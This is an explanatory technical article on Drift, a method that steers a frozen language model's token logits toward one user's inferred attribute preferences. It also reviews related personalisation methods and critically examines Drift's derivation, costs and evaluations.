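# Drift: steering a language model toward one user's preferences as it writes

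## The problem of aligning a model with one person

Drift fits a large language model's answers to one user's tastes without retraining the model. It starts from a few dozen records of which of two answers the user preferred, works out how strongly the user favours or dislikes named traits such as "concise" or "emotional", and shifts the model's choice of words to match as the model writes. The name does not refer to preferences drifting over time. Kim, Lee and colleagues introduced the method in a February 2025 preprint from Seoul National University, Sogang University and NAVER AI Lab. They also presented it at an ICLR 2025 workshop on human-AI alignment, under the title *Drift: Efficient Implicit Personalization of Large Language Models*. The final paper, with Thibaut Thonet as a sixth author, came out in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

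The paper's main claim differs between versions. According to the preprint, Drift significantly outperforms baselines built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of aligning a model with what people like. According to the conference abstract, Drift needs only 50 to 100 examples to perform comparably to standard RLHF.

### Learning from choices between answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training on ordinary text makes the model produce similar text, but its answers may not be the ones people want.

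RLHF closes the gap with preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

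$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers with recorded choices, usually thousands of pairs, to produce scores that make those choices as probable as possible.

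RLHF then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, at a price for wandering off:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here π_base is the model before alignment, π_θ is the model in training, and the KL divergence measures how far π_θ has moved from π_base. The parameter β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is only an approximation, and a language model trained only to maximize its score will produce odd, badly written text that still scores well.

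This problem has an exact solution, which one can write down without training anything:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The aligned model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β means stronger steering. For example, if the base model gives the only two possible answers 80% and 20%, and the less likely one has a reward higher by 1, its probability rises to about 40% with β = 1 and to about 65% with β = 0.5.

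### Aligning a model while it writes

In principle, one could use the formula to skip training and sample from the solution directly. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could give, which is infeasible to compute for all but very short answers.

The way around it uses a second, much smaller model. Tune the small model on the preference pairs and keep a copy from before the tuning. If the tuned copy has reached the RLHF solution, the same formula read backwards gives the reward: it equals β times the logarithm of the tuned model's probability over the untuned model's, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry comparisons ignore such constants, and so does softmax. The difference between the two small models can thus stand in for the reward, token by token, inside the large one:

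$$\pi^*(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(h_{\text{large}} + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(h_{\text{small, tuned}} - h_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)\Big)$$

where each *h* is a list of logits for the next token. The large model stays frozen: its parameters never change. Tokens that tuning made likelier in the small model get a push in the large one, and the others get held back. The step from whole answers to single tokens is an approximation, since normalising at every token does not in general give the same distribution as normalising once over complete answers.

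*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) made this arithmetic practical. The combined system beat the small tuned model alone in every scenario except for a 0.1-point difference on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, so steering preserved the large model's abilities. The models must share a vocabulary, because subtracting one model's logits from another's makes sense only if both sets refer to the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies the arithmetic to bytes, which all text shares, instead of tokens.

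### What changes when there is one user

None of this yet helps with an individual. Tuning even a small model takes preference data, and Kim and colleagues point out that one person will never supply the thousands of pairs that a reward model needs. In PRISM, a public dataset of human preferences gathered in conversations with more than a thousand people, each participant left 19.5 examples on average. A provider with millions of users also cannot afford to train and store a model for each. Kim and colleagues argue that people are bad at describing what they like, which is a problem for the obvious cheaper alternative of having users do so in a system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. They cite psychological work going back to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper on how poorly people report their own mental processes.

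The first two reasons are hard to dispute. The claim about self-description needs evidence from language models, and there is some. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) compared system prompts that PRISM participants wrote for themselves with preferences inferred from participants' choices. The self-written prompts did help, producing answers that beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Answers based on inferred preferences won 76.7% of the time with five choices and 80.2% with ten. The gap is suggestive at best, because language models judged the answers in place of the users and many of the preference labels were synthetic.

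Kim and colleagues call the preferences that Drift works from "implicit". Drift's users deliberately choose between two answers, but the reason for their choice stays implicit. The term can mislead because in research on recommendation systems, implicit feedback usually means traces such as clicks or reading time. Explicit personalisation starts from what users say they want, through instructions such as "be brief" or slider settings.

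### Separate service or one shared policy

Personalised alignment, which fits a model to one individual, is part of pluralistic alignment, the wider field of designing AI systems for people with different values and preferences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular attribute or perspective when directed to. A distributional pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given reference population would.

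Drift comes closest to steerable pluralism, and Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as one of its important applications. But in their definition the model is given an attribute and tested on whether its answer is faithful to it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point more sharply, saying that a model does not pass merely by changing its output under steering. Drift must first guess the attributes from the user's choices, so it can fail by guessing wrongly as well as by expressing a right guess badly. Good-looking output can also hide a failure. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models meant to follow an organisation's decision policy, reports a domain in which models reached similar accuracy even though they differed widely in how well their decision process matched the policy. This hardly matters for a taste like brevity, because the user wants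 a property of the output itself, but it matters more when the attributes describe values.

Steering also requires someone to decide which attributes are acceptable. In Drift, whoever writes the list of traits makes that decision. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes.

Standard RLHF pools preference pairs from many users as if they came from one person and trains a single policy. Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats human variation as noise. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the pooled reward model scores the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither user. If 70% of users prefer the formal answer, the Bradley-Terry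 fit scores it about 0.85 higher, and the other 30% get a model that favors the answer they like less.

Pooling has a strong advantage, though, because it provides more data. Lee and colleagues measured held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which a method picks the answer the user preferred. On PRISM, a plain pooled reward model reached 60.1% and their personalised method reached 61.8%. On a dataset of simulated users with very diverse tastes, the figures were 90.4% and 95.3%. Personalisation helps where people disagree and the method can detect their disagreement from little evidence, but on PRISM it added less than two points.

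### Where to put the preferences

A system that serves users separately can apply each user's preferences through the prompt, trained parameters, or the logits. A prompt is the easiest option. It needs no training, the user can read and edit it, and it works with models that only return text, but somebody has to find the right words or the right pieces of the user's history. Trained parameters, such as a small add-on module for each user, can capture patterns that nobody has put into words, but they require training and storage for each person. Steering the logits leaves the large model unchanged and lets one copy serve everyone, though it requires access to those logits and extra computation for every token.

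Drift's nearest predecessor among the logit methods is PAD (Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time), for which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model to serve all users. At each step, the reward model scores the ten most likely next tokens, given a stated preference and the text so far. The system then picks the token with the highest sum of reward and ordinary log-probability. On one set of test prompts, GPT-4 as judge preferred PAD's answers to the base model's 84% of the time on average when the target was a single quality (helpful, harmless or humorous). Naming the quality in a prompt instead won 78% of the time. Generation with PAD took two to three times as long and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory. Stronger steering raised the rewards only up to a point, after which helpfulness and harmlessness began to fall.

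Drift takes a set of the user's choices as input, whereas PAD takes a description. Unlike PAD, Drift trains no reward model and gets its signals from a small model run with different system prompts.

Drift describes a user's preferences with attributes that its designers named in advance, whereas PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, learns what to measure from other people's preferences. It takes preference pairs from many users and looks for a handful of reward components whose weighted sums reproduce everyone's choices, much as a film recommender finds dimensions of taste in a table of ratings. A new user then needs only a set of weights, which PReF estimates from 10 to 20 questions, each chosen to reduce the greatest remaining uncertainty about those weights. Fifteen such questions were as effective as more than 40 random ones.

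Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with human volunteers, which is rare in this literature. Each of the 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set that person's weights, and the other 15 tested them. Volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The sample is small, but each volunteer judged answers personalised for them.

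*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is based on the same idea, with weights that cannot be negative and must sum to one. Like Kim and colleagues, Bose and colleagues are doubtful about relying on users to describe their own preferences, because users may find it hard to specify the weights they want.

Learned components can capture differences that no designer thought of, but they require data in which many people judged the same pairs. Most public datasets lack this, and Shenfeld and colleagues had to fill out PRISM with synthetic judgments. Someone also has to inspect a learned component afterwards to find out what it means. A named attribute has a clear meaning from the start, needs no other users' data, and takes one sentence to add. However, a taste missing from the list can be represented only as a mixture of the listed attributes.

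VRF (Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learned components of PReF and LoRe but represents each user as a probability distribution, so the estimate is less certain for someone with only three recorded choices, or with contradictory ones. *EXACT* (2026) still uses explicit attributes and lets a user's preferences vary with the topic.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, question whether effort is best spent on steering each token. They had a model write up to 64 candidate answers and found that the pool usually included well-matched ones, but ordinary reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain from choosing among them. A tiny ranking model, which reads the user's history and needs no labelled pairs from that user, picked much better. When the same ranker steered a single answer as it was being written, it did about as well as choosing the best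 of two to four candidates on two of three kinds of task, and worse on the third. Their steering acts only where the model is uncertain about the next token and works differently from Drift's, so the result doesn't test Drift directly, but it suggests that decoding-time steering may leave much of the available personalisation unused.

Two recent methods draw on records that users leave behind anyway, whereas Drift needs someone to choose between answers a few dozen times. *FleetPilot* (2026) builds steering vectors, which are directions for shifting a model's internal activity, from a user's old logs. It shows the model the same question and answer twice, once with context from that user's history and once with context from other people's. *UPSHIFT* (2026) extracts a direction for each user from past conversations, although the users in its personalisation test were language models playing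 profiles, and the results depended on how the direction was extracted and how strongly it was applied.

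## How Drift infers a user's preferences and applies them

Drift first turns a user's recorded choices into a list of attribute weights, a stage called Drift Approximation. In the second stage, Drift Decoding, it uses those weights to shift the frozen model's logits at every token. Both stages take their signals from a small model. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, this was Llama 1B for a frozen Llama 8B and Gemma 2B for a frozen Gemma 9B.

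### The list of attributes

Drift first needs someone to write down the traits a user might care about. Kim and colleagues wrote 41, each as a one-sentence system prompt, plus the neutral prompt "You are an AI assistant." *EXACT*, which borrows the list, sorts the traits into style, tone, expertise and values. It gives only a few examples of each group, so most of the placements below are approximate.

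| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Style | formal, concise, vivid, easy, creative, old-fashioned, internet slang, proverb, exclamatory, storyteller, vague |
| Tone | direct, empathetic, modest, respect, persuasive, emotion, humor, energy, critical, sycophant, pessimistic |
| Expertise | analytic, code, engineer, social |
| Values and outlook | principled, utilitarian, hedonist, realist, meritocratic, myopic, flexible, spontaneous, collectivist, individualistic, western, eastern, conspiracy, tech industry priority, eco-friendly |

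The prompt defines what each attribute means, and the attribute's short name can be misleading. "Social" means expertise in sociology, not friendliness, and "vivid" means the use of rhetorical devices. Kim and colleagues used the plainest prompt template they could and note that other wordings may change performance slightly.

The Drift paper recommends trying as many traits as possible, since a longer list is more likely to contain whatever the user cares about. But with 41 traits and 20 recorded choices, a few traits will line up with the choices by luck, a problem the paper doesn't mention.

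### Scoring answers by differential prompting

The next step measures how well each recorded answer fits each attribute. The small model doesn't write anything here. It reads an existing answer under a given system prompt and assigns a probability to every token, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. Drift does this once with the attribute's prompt *s*ᵢ and once with the neutral prompt *s*₀, and takes the difference:

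$$r_i(x, y) = \log \pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x, s_i) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x, s_0)$$

The log-probability of an answer under "You are a humorous AI assistant" mostly reflects how long and how predictable the answer is. Length and predictability have largely the same effect under the neutral prompt, so subtracting the neutral log-probability leaves the effect of the word "humorous". Kim and colleagues call this differential prompting in the preprint and use the term "contrastive system prompts" in the conference abstract.

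Suppose the answer a user chose has a log-probability of −60.0 under the neutral prompt and −59.2 under the "concise" prompt. Its score for concision is the difference, +0.8. The rejected answer's log-probability falls from −140.0 to −141.2, so it scores −1.2. This pair contributes the difference between the two scores, 2.0, to the weight for "concise".

The difference can serve as a reward for the same reason that the difference between a tuned small model and its untuned copy can. Drift replaces the tuned model with the same small model given a different instruction, which avoids building a dataset and training a model for each of 41 traits. This assumes that an instruction changes the small model's probabilities roughly as training for the trait would. That seems plausible for "concise" but less so for "meritocratic" or "utilitarian", where the prompt may do little more than make a one-billion-parameter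 model favour words associated with the label.

Kim and colleagues concede that differential prompting may fail to capture some attributes, but reply that unreliable attributes are unlikely to be used for writing. This is only partly reassuring, because random errors cancel out over hundreds of preference pairs, but over a few dozen they can add up and give an unreliable attribute a large weight.

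### From scores to weights

For each pair, Drift subtracts the rejected answer's scores (**L**) from the chosen answer's scores (**W**), one attribute at a time. It then looks for the weights **p** that give the chosen answers the greatest total lead, while keeping the length of **p** fixed at 1. Kim and colleagues describe this as a quadratic program, but it needs no solver. The best **p** points in the same direction as the total of the differences, so one adds up the differences over all pairs and divides by the length of the result:

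$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{d}_n}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{d}_n \rVert}$$

Each **d** is one pair's row of differences, **W** − **L**. Here is the calculation for two pairs and three attributes:

| | Concise | Formal | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| W − L, first pair | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| W − L, second pair | 1.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
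| Weight (sum divided by 5) | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The divisor is 5 because the length of (3, 0, −4) is √(9 + 16) = 5. This user likes concise answers, but their dislike of humorous ones is stronger. They show no consistent preference about formality.

Drift keeps the seven of the 41 weights that are largest in absolute value, so strong dislikes survive as well as strong likes. It drops the rest because each attribute kept adds computation for every token. Kim and colleagues describe no rescaling after this cut, so users with many mild preferences would get weaker steering. If all 41 weights were equally large, the seven kept would have a combined length of only 0.41, while a user with a few dominant tastes would keep nearly the full length of 1.

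### Steering the next token

When the user sends a new prompt, the frozen model computes its logits as usual. The small model reads the same prompt and the answer so far under the neutral instruction and under each of the seven attribute instructions. Drift adds the weighted differences to the frozen model's logits:

$$h_{\text{Drift}} = h_{\text{frozen}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i\,(h_i - h_{\text{base}})$$

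After softmax, the system samples a token, appends it to the answer and starts again. Drift's formula has the same form as the one earlier decoding-time methods took from the closed-form solution of RLHF, but it uses a weighted sum of prompted models instead of one tuned model.

For example, the frozen model might give two tokens equal probability at some point in its answer to the user from the table. The "concise" prompt raises the small model's logit for the first token by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The "humorous" prompt lowers the first by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25. Weighted by this user's preferences, the changes total 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.8) × (−0.25) = 0.5 for the first token and (−0.8) × 0.25 = −0.2 for the second, so the first leads by 0.7 before scaling.

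Kim and colleagues set β to 0.5, which doubles the lead to 1.4 and raises the first token's probability from 50% to about 80%. With β at 1, the probability would be about 67%. The setting matters when comparing results because *EXACT* later retested Drift with a default β of 1.0, which halves the steering strength.

A negative weight steers the model away from a trait but doesn't specify what should replace it. In the example, the user's dislike of humour raises the first token's score only because the "humorous" prompt made that token less likely.

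### Does the weight formula follow from Bradley-Terry?

Kim and colleagues derive the formula from the Bradley-Terry model. The derivation is sound for a single pair. The probability of the user's choice is σ(**d** · **p**), where **d** is the pair's row of differences. Since σ always rises with its input, the **p** that maximises **d** · **p** also maximises the probability. They fix the length of **p** because it would otherwise grow without limit.

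With several pairs, the equivalence no longer holds, because Bradley-Terry multiplies the probabilities of all the choices, and a product of σ's doesn't always increase with the sum of their inputs. Suppose one set of weights gives two chosen answers leads of 10 and −1, and another gives them leads of 1 and 1. Drift's criterion scores the first set higher, 9 against 2, even though the first set gets one of the two choices wrong. Under Bradley-Terry, the second set makes the observed choices about twice as probable (53% against 27%). This objection and the others below come from working through the algebra, not from the paper.

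Drift's formula gives the direction of the first step in a pairwise logistic regression, the standard way to fit Bradley-Terry weights. The regression starts with all weights at zero and improves them step by step. At zero, every pair counts equally, so the first step points exactly along the sum of the differences.

Stopping there helps when data are scarce. With 41 attributes and no more than 41 pairs, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every recorded choice, and a regression without a penalty on large weights will fit the noise in those choices too. A strong penalty prevents this, and the stronger it is, the closer the regression's answer comes to Drift's direction. A provider using regression could loosen the penalty as a user's record grows, but Drift's formula has no such adjustment.

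Kim and colleagues compared their formula with logistic regression for one PRISM user and found the regression unstable and less accurate with few examples. But their regression labelled every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, as if answers were good or bad in themselves. They reasonably conclude that preferences are relative and that absolute labels make overfitting more likely. They didn't test a pairwise regression, which, like Drift, treats preferences as relative.

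*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a test similar to the missing one. It also describes a user by weights on named features, and fits the weights by maximising the probability of the user's choices under the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false optimum, and fitting eight simulated users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor. On one of its two datasets, accuracy held up with as few as 16 questions.

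Thonet and colleagues also tested the method that Kim and colleagues cite as the basis for their absolute labels. Given the same 20 features, it was between 2.5 and 10.4 points less accurate on test questions than the relative fit. This supports Kim and colleagues' case for relative judgments, though the two methods also differed in how they obtained scores from the language model. It doesn't support the idea that regression itself is too fragile for small data. The comparison with Drift is loose, because each of the 16 questions offered four answers, which provide more information than a single pair, and a language model rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of supplying log-probabilities.

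### What the formula ignores

The sum treats attributes as unrelated, but many overlap. *EXACT* notes that "formal" often goes with "respect", that "direct" and "concise" both encourage brevity, and that "analytic" can overlap with "engineer" or "code". Drift counts a shared trait once for each label. If the worked example had a fourth attribute, "direct", whose scores matched those for "concise", the weights would become about 0.51 for each of the two and −0.69 for "humorous". The combined weight on brevity would rise from 0.6 to 1.03, although the user's choices had not changed. A regression would split the weight between the two labels. Overlapping attributes also waste places among the seven that Drift keeps.

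Another problem is that scores tend to grow with answer length, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens and Drift doesn't divide by the number of tokens. If a prompt changes each token's log-probability by 0.02 on average, a 50-token answer scores 1 and a 500-token answer scores 10, so one pair of essays can outweigh many pairs of short replies.

The same goes for prompts that change the small model's probabilities a lot. An instruction to use proverbs or internet slang probably changes them more than an instruction to be realistic, so it can get a larger weight even when the user's choices are equally consistent. Dividing each attribute's scores by their typical size would be an easy correction.

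Fixing the length of **p** at 1 discards information about how strong the evidence is. A user whose choices nearly cancel out, with a sum of (0.03, 0, −0.04), gets the same weights as the user in the example. Even someone who chose answers at random would get a profile that Drift applies at full strength. The operator has to compensate by adjusting β, for instance by raising it for users whose held-out choices the weights fail to predict. Lee and colleagues' VRF handles the problem more directly by using a probability distribution for each user.

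### Reading a profile

Each weight belongs to a named trait, so a person can inspect what Drift has inferred. Kim and colleagues inspect the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, before Drift scales the weight vector to length 1. Their example is a PRISM participant, user1280, who reported using language models only for language learning. This user's profile shows "concise" at +1.46, "old-fashioned" at −1.19, "exclamatory" at −1.10 and "proverb" at −1.09.

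These numbers are logarithms of ratios. A value of +1.46 means that switching from the neutral prompt to the "concise" one typically multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by about 4.3. A value near zero may mean that the user doesn't care about the attribute, or that strong preferences in both directions cancelled out. Because the scales differ between attributes, the signs are more reliable than the exact ranking.

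Kim and colleagues explain that archaic English, exclamations and proverbs could hinder a learner. This explanation is sensible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that they know too little about PRISM's participants to explain why particular attributes stand out.

A recorded choice can have more than one explanation. When two models were asked whether UFO sightings are being hidden from the public, this user chose a 42-word answer that was open to the idea over a more neutral 71-word answer. Kim and colleagues take this as a preference for openness over neutrality, but a preference for brevity would explain it equally well. They found Drift's own answer to the question more open, but it wasn't concise. It began with a caveat and then gave a numbered list of at least four reasons. A correct entry in the profile therefore doesn't guarantee that the trait will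 show in the text.

### Cost

Drift only has to do the fitting once for each user. For 100 pairs, the small model scores 200 answers under each of 42 prompts, which takes 8,400 passes. In each pass, the model reads a finished answer all at once, which is much faster than writing it. Drift then needs to store only 41 numbers for the user.

With seven attributes and the neutral prompt, Drift runs the small model eight times for every token it generates, in addition to the frozen model's own pass. Judging by parameter counts, eight passes through a 1B model take about as much arithmetic as one pass through an 8B model, so the computation per token roughly doubles. With Gemma's 2B and 9B models, it nearly triples. The proportional increase is smaller when the frozen model is much larger, and would be a little over a tenth for a 70B model with a 1B helper.

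The delay can be smaller than these figures suggest, because the eight passes can run in parallel with each other and with the frozen model's. Kim and colleagues see this as Drift's advantage over ARGS, which uses a reward model to score the top candidate tokens only after the large model has proposed them. Best-of-N sampling, which writes several complete answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, multiplies the large model's work by the number of answers. Drift's parallel passes need only one copy of the small model, but they take memory to store separate intermediate results for each of the eight prompts.

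*EXACT* avoids most of this by adding the names of three chosen attributes to the user's prompt and using a single model to write the response. Its personalisation steps take 5.27% of the time needed to produce an answer.

### Faults in use, and remedies

Like other methods that add one model's logits to another's, Drift needs both models to use the same tokenizer, so in practice the small model must come from the same family as the large one. This requirement applies only when Drift generates text, because the small model scores recorded answers on its own. *EXACT* retested Drift and handled mismatched vocabularies approximately, by matching tokens with the same text. Doing the arithmetic on bytes instead of tokens would be a more principled solution.

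Steering also makes the frozen model's next token less predictable. Kim and colleagues measured the average entropy of the next token, which is 0 bits when the choice is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. Steering raised it from about 0.27 to about 0.63 bits, roughly like going from a 95/5 split between two tokens to an 84/16 split. This makes the answers more varied but also increases the risk of picking a bad token.

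Kim and colleagues therefore advise combining Drift with top-k sampling, which samples from only the *k* most likely tokens, or top-p sampling, which samples from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. They used top-p with *p* at 0.9. Because this filtering happens after steering, it can't catch every mistake. If the frozen model gives a token a probability of 1% and steering adds 3 to its logit relative to the others, its probability rises to about 17%, and it can easily pass the filter. Limiting the candidates to the tokens the frozen model ranks highest before steering, as PAD does, would be stricter.

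To update a profile, the provider runs 84 scoring passes on each new pair and adds the differences to the running sum, with no retraining. Kim and colleagues suggest that this lets a provider follow changes in taste as they happen, and that attributes with highly variable scores could guide which comparisons to show the user next. However, a plain sum counts old and new pairs equally, so someone who has recorded 50 choices and then changes their mind would need about 50 more to cancel the old ones. Giving older pairs less weight would reduce that number. Adding an attribute later also means scoring the old answers again, so a provider that wants this option has to keep the user's recorded choices as well as the 41 numbers.

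## How well Drift works in tests

Kim and colleagues tested Drift's two stages separately. For the first, they measured how often the attribute weights pick the answer a user preferred, and for the second, how often a judge prefers Drift's text to what the frozen model writes unaided. Their accuracies and win rates come from the February 2025 preprint. A year later, *EXACT* retested the method on other users.

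### Invented personas and real people

No public dataset of human choices had enough of them per person to train a reliable judge, so Kim and colleagues built a synthetic one called Perspective. They took ten personas, including a seasoned consultant in construction and engineering, from Multifacet, an earlier dataset that creates persona descriptions by combining separate dimensions. For each persona, they selected related questions that each came with three ready-made answers. GPT-4 scored the answers while following a system prompt that described the persona, and they used the scores to choose the preferred answer. The difference in scores can be small. In the only example shown in the preprint, the preferred answer scored 5 and the rejected one scored 4.

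Each persona has about 7,600 preference pairs, enough to train a "gold" reward model, a Llama 8B model that predicts more than 85% of held-out choices. This model serves as an upper bound in the prediction test and as a judge in the writing test.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 real people in 75 countries, collected during 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants wrote an opening message and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each later turn. Researchers turn these ratings into preference pairs, and one opening message with four answers can yield up to six pairs.

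Kim and colleagues picked six PRISM users with more than 50 pairs each, although their appendix puts the maximum per user at 50. Even these unusually active users provide few pairs for testing. If a user has 55 pairs and 40 are used for fitting, 15 remain, and each choice changes the accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

### Predicting choices

On Perspective, reward models trained on fewer than 500 pairs stayed below 60% held-out accuracy (guessing gives 50%). Drift did better with 50 pairs than a reward model with 500, and its results varied less. Drift improved sharply up to 100 pairs and then levelled off. On PRISM, reward models trained on 10 to 40 choices from one user performed close to chance, while Drift made useful predictions with 40.

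A reward model has to learn from the pairs what distinguishes one answer from another, whereas Drift starts with 41 ready-made measurements and only estimates one number for each. More pairs make those estimates steadier but add no new measurements, which would explain the plateau. Small reward models trained on all of a persona's data reached nearly 80%, and Kim and colleagues accept that standard methods may overtake Drift when a user has supplied plenty of data.

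The preprint's introduction reports that Drift reaches 70% accuracy with 50 examples, but this figure is for one PRISM participant, user1008. The same sentence also reports that Drift beats a reward model trained on 500 examples. That result must come from Perspective, since no PRISM user has 500 examples.

To test whether Drift's lead comes from its weighting formula or its attributes, Kim and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the attribute scores with those of a reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This version was less accurate than ordinary Drift. They conclude that five qualities are too few to describe individual taste.

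A second experiment suggests that the choice of attributes matters more than their number. With 40 pairs per user, cutting the list from 40 attributes to 10 reduced accuracy only a little, and even five attributes did clearly better than HelpSteer2's five. The losses were somewhat larger on PRISM than on Perspective. But the comparison with HelpSteer2 favours Drift, which picks a different five for each user from a long list, while HelpSteer2's five are the same for everybody. HelpSteer2's attributes also include correctness and coherence, which most people want, so these two do little to distinguish one user from another.

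Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the PRISM participants' self-introductions and stated wishes and asked it to predict their choices. It was right about 57% of the time. From this, they cautiously suggest that people's descriptions of themselves miss much of what they prefer. Caution is warranted because they report no score for GPT-4 without the descriptions, and because PRISM choices are hard to predict by any method. Even Lee and colleagues' personalised reward model was right only about 62% of the time.

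The prediction test also lacks a comparison with a reward model trained on preferences pooled from many users. If a user picks the better-written answer most of the time, Drift can fit weights that predict that user's later choices without capturing anything personal. The reward models that Drift beat were each trained on only one user's pairs, so they could not learn what people like in general.

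### Writing answers for the personas

In the writing test, each method got 100 preference pairs from a Perspective persona. The judge then compared each method's answers with the unsteered model's. The table gives win rates, so 0.50 means no improvement.

| Method | Gold reward model, Llama 8B | Gold reward model, Gemma 9B | GPT judge, Llama 8B | GPT judge, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
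| DPA | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ARGS | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Drift ranked first with both models and under both judges. Its lead over the unsteered model was moderate, since the judges still preferred the unsteered answer in well over a third of comparisons. The preprint does not report error bars or the number of prompts behind these figures.

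The baselines were at a disadvantage with only 100 pairs to train on. PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF), ARGS and best-of-10 all depend on a reward model, which is right less than 60% of the time when trained on so few pairs. PPO made the answers worse because it trained on that model's unreliable scores. DPO trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model, but it learned little from only 100. The table therefore supports the claim that Drift beats these methods when each has 100 pairs from one user. It doesn't compare Drift with RLHF on the amounts of data people normally use for RLHF.

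The most informative comparison is with DPA, which trains a model to follow weights on several qualities. Kim and colleagues gave it the weights that Drift's formula found for the HelpSteer2 attributes, and it came second throughout. This hints that Drift's advantage comes more from inferring the preferences than from steering the logits. Best-of-10 sampling ranked by Drift's attribute scores would have separated the two effects, as would a prompt naming the seven chosen attributes, but the preprint includes neither test.

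Both judges also depend on GPT models. GPT-4 labelled the personas' choices, the gold reward model was trained on those labels, and the other judge is itself a GPT model. Kim and colleagues chose this setup so that the same criteria would govern the training labels and the evaluation, which is hard to arrange with people. This cleanly tests whether Drift can recover a known set of preferences. However, Drift works by breaking preferences down into described traits, so a persona built from such traits and applied consistently by a language model is close to an ideal user for it.

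### The Civil War answer

No PRISM user rated an answer written by Drift. Kim and colleagues instead print three examples. In the main one, user1008 asked for information about the Civil War and remarked that the topic had caused much disagreement. The user preferred an answer in which the model promised to help clarify people's differences of opinion and asked which aspect to discuss. In the rejected answer, the model explained that, as a language model, it had no opinions or biases, and it also ended by asking what the user wanted.

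Kim and colleagues infer that user1008 likes to see opposing viewpoints on sensitive topics instead of neutrality, but irritation at the disclaimer would explain the choice just as well. Drift's answer calls the topic sensitive and complex, gives the dates of the war, and asks whether the user wants to know about its causes, its battles, its aftermath, or the Confederate or Union point of view. It doesn't present either side's view. The unsteered Llama introduces its answer as a neutral, fact-based overview and then begins that overview, naming slavery, states' rights, and economic and cultural differences as causes. For someone who asked for information, the unsteered answer may well be more useful.

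A second example has a similar weakness. User1247 asked whether an AI would need to talk with God to conclude that God exists. Kim and colleagues write that Drift "definitively argues" that an AI cannot believe in God, but the text they print only calls forming such an opinion "challenging" and says AI systems "may not have the capacity" for it.

They acknowledge the gap and call for benchmarks that bring the same users back to judge new answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' test with 28 volunteers shows this is feasible on a small scale.

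### "Significantly outperforms" or "comparable"

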